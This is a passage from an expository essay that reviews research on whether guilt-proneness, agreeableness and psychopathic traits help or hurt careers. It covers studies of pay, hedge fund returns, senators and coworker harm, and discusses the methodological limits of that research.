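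Many bosses can be unpleasant even if unpleasant people have no advantage in getting promoted. If a fifth of new recruits are disagreeable and they rise as often as everyone else, a fifth of bosses will be disagreeable too. People who have worked for several bosses will probably remember a disagreeable one, and may wrongly conclude that his nastiness got him the job.

### Agreeableness and pay

High pay does not always come with power. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a well-paid lawyer who has little power in her firm. Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst (2012) used surveys of American workers to study income. Agreeable people earned less than disagreeable ones, and the gap was much larger among men. In an accompanying experiment, people choosing candidates for management were also less inclined to pick agreeable men.

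This is some of the best evidence that being nice has a financial cost. But agreeableness isn't the same as having a conscience. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* suggests that agreeable employees get on well with others, which should suit them to leading a team, but that they also compete less, trust people too easily, and may give up their own advancement to please someone else.

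A person can avoid those handicaps and still be honest. A contractor who returns every overpayment but charges for every hour and refuses to drop her price may well earn more than one who pads his bills but is too timid to chase clients who don't pay. She might also score lower on an agreeableness questionnaire. So the income gap may come from being too accommodating rather than from guilt.

Tough bargaining can also increase the agent's gain without increasing the joint gain. If an employee gets a $5,000 rise by threatening to leave, she gains $5,000 and her employer loses $5,000. The joint gain grows only if the higher pay leads her to work better or stay longer.

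### Hedge funds and the Senate

*Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner, 2017) measured performance by investment returns, which are more objective than colleagues' opinions. The researchers coded the nonverbal behaviour of 101 hedge fund managers in recorded interviews for signs of dark traits, then compared the scores with the returns of the managers' funds from 2005 to 2015.

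According to Fortune (2017), which confuses "psychopathic" with "psychotic", the average return was 7.27% a year, and managers high in psychopathy fell 0.88% short of that. If this means 0.88 percentage points a year, $1 million would have grown over ten years to about $2.02 million with an average manager and $1.86 million with a more psychopathic one, a difference of about $160,000.

Clients lost most of this money, as the British Psychological Society points out in its account of the study. Ten Brinke told Financial Advisor that more psychopathic people can usually "talk the talk, but not walk the walk". Many a hedge fund charges a yearly fee on the money it manages, however it performs, so a charming manager with poor returns can still get rich if he keeps attracting investors.

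This method avoids the risk of managers flattering themselves on a questionnaire. But a cold manner in an interview is only indirect evidence that a manager feels little guilt, and 101 managers is a small sample for studying something as unpredictable as investment returns. Most of the managers also scored fairly low on all three dark traits, so the study provides little evidence about extreme cases.

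Ten Brinke and other colleagues had earlier looked for similar signs in US senators' behaviour. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, senators who showed behaviour linked to psychopathy were less likely to get colleagues to co-sponsor their bills, while those who showed courage, humanity and justice were the most effective. Causation could run the other way, since a senator with many allies has less reason to be harsh.

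The study included only senators, who had all already won an election, so it can't show whether ruthlessness helped any of them win. Anderson's research on organisations can't show this either. He told Medical Xpress (2020) that electoral politics works differently, but he expects disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping the allies they need. The senators who struggled to find co-sponsors would fit this prediction.

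### Guilt-prone people at work

Rebecca Schaumberg and Francis Flynn (2012) found that guilt-prone people were more likely to emerge as leaders in groups that had to solve problems without an appointed leader. They also found that guilt-prone business students got higher leadership ratings from people who had worked with them. They attribute both results to a sense of responsibility for other people. Levine and colleagues later used the same explanation for why guilt-prone people returned more money in trust games.

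Guilt-proneness seems to help people both become leaders and lead well, at least among students and young managers. Psychopathy and narcissism, by contrast, help people become leaders but don't make them better at leading. People who work together for an hour may notice who worries about letting the group down. It's less clear that a board choosing a chief executive would notice this, or count it in the candidate's favour.

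Flynn and Schaumberg (2012) found that guilt-prone employees put more effort into their work and felt more attached to their employer. The employer benefits from this, and so does the employee if the effort earns her a promotion. But she may just do more work for the same salary, and she may stay too long in a bad job because leaving would feel like a betrayal.

Taya Cohen and her colleagues found that guilt-prone employees less often admitted to misconduct such as taking office supplies, claiming false expenses or being rude to colleagues. In a later project (2014), they followed employees for three months and asked both the employees and their co-workers what the employees had done. People with what the researchers called high moral character did less harm and helped more, according to both groups.

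The co-workers' reports matter because a guilt-prone person might behave as badly as anyone else and be too ashamed to admit it. But co-workers see only some of what an employee does and probably miss the secret wrongs that guilt is supposed to prevent. The project's measure of moral character also combined guilt-proneness with several other traits, such as self-control and concern for others, so guilt may explain only part of the difference.

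### Boldness without cruelty

A problem with psychopathy questionnaires is that they combine low guilt with traits that could help a career. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work* separates boldness, which is confidence and calm under pressure, from meanness and disinhibition. Fewer than 300 workers answered questionnaires twice. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on boldness the first time reported performance 0.32 standard deviations higher the second time, and well-being 0.56 standard deviations higher.

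Subordinates also described bold managers as less abusive than others and mean or disinhibited managers as more abusive. If this is right, a fearless surgeon or firefighter may score high on part of a psychopathy questionnaire and still feel terrible about harming a patient or leaving someone behind.

This may explain why Landay and Harms think a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies could be ideal in a leader. They describe the advantage as the courage to make hard decisions in uncertain times, which doesn't require indifference to the people affected. However, bold people may also overstate their own performance. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an internet survey of 3,388 people that focused on leadership, found mostly small associations.

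### The people missing from the samples

Studies of people in work leave out those whose behaviour has cost them their jobs. Suppose 100 ruthless people and 900 ordinary people start careers in the same year, and 15 of the ruthless people and 90 of the others become executives. A researcher who surveys the executives will find that 14% are ruthless, although only 10% of the recruits were, and may conclude that ruthlessness helps people's careers. But if 40 of the ruthless recruits and 45 of the others were sacked or went to prison, a ruthless recruit was eight times as likely to fail that badly and only one and a half times as likely to become an executive.

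Those numbers are invented, but O'Boyle and colleagues did exclude prisoners and psychiatric patients from their analysis, and employers had screened many of the police officers in it before hiring them. Both narrow the range of scores, which usually weakens correlations. On the main psychopathy scale, workers' scores varied about 77% as much as those of the people used to develop it. Adjusting for this would strengthen the correlation between psychopathy and job performance only from −0.10 to about −0.13. O'Boyle and colleagues didn't make the adjustment because they wanted to describe working adults, and because the people used to develop the scale included many patients.

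Self-reports are another problem, because a skilled manipulator has good reason to deny being one, particularly on a questionnaire from a possible employer. Questionnaires on Machiavellianism also measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how well they do it. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that intelligent Machiavellians may perform very well even if the average one doesn't. An average across skilled and unskilled manipulators wouldn't show this.

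The link with misconduct may be overstated for a different reason. Some questionnaires on dark traits include questions about fights and arrests, and some measures of misconduct cover similar behaviour. People who admit to fighting on both make the trait look like a better predictor of misconduct than it is, because the researchers have partly measured the same behaviour twice.

### Losses that fall on other people

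Even accurate measures of individual success would miss much of the harm callous people do to an organisation. *When it's not safe to be me* reports that employees who see their managers as more psychopathic are more distressed and emotionally exhausted. In studies like this, employees rate both their manager and their own state, and exhausted employees may judge their managers more harshly. But if the manager causes even part of the exhaustion, it may not appear in his performance review.

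O'Boyle and colleagues similarly note that researchers have mostly compared a person's traits with that person's own performance, and know much less about how someone with dark traits affects coworkers' output. The experiments on rudeness in hospitals suggest the effect could be large, since a few insults from a stranger made whole medical teams work worse.

Suppose the contractor joins a large building firm and takes the credit for a design that two junior colleagues produced. The firm promotes her and raises her salary by $10,000. Both colleagues resign, and the firm spends $15,000 replacing each of them. A researcher following her career would record a promotion and a pay raise, although the firm has lost $30,000 and two kitchen designers.
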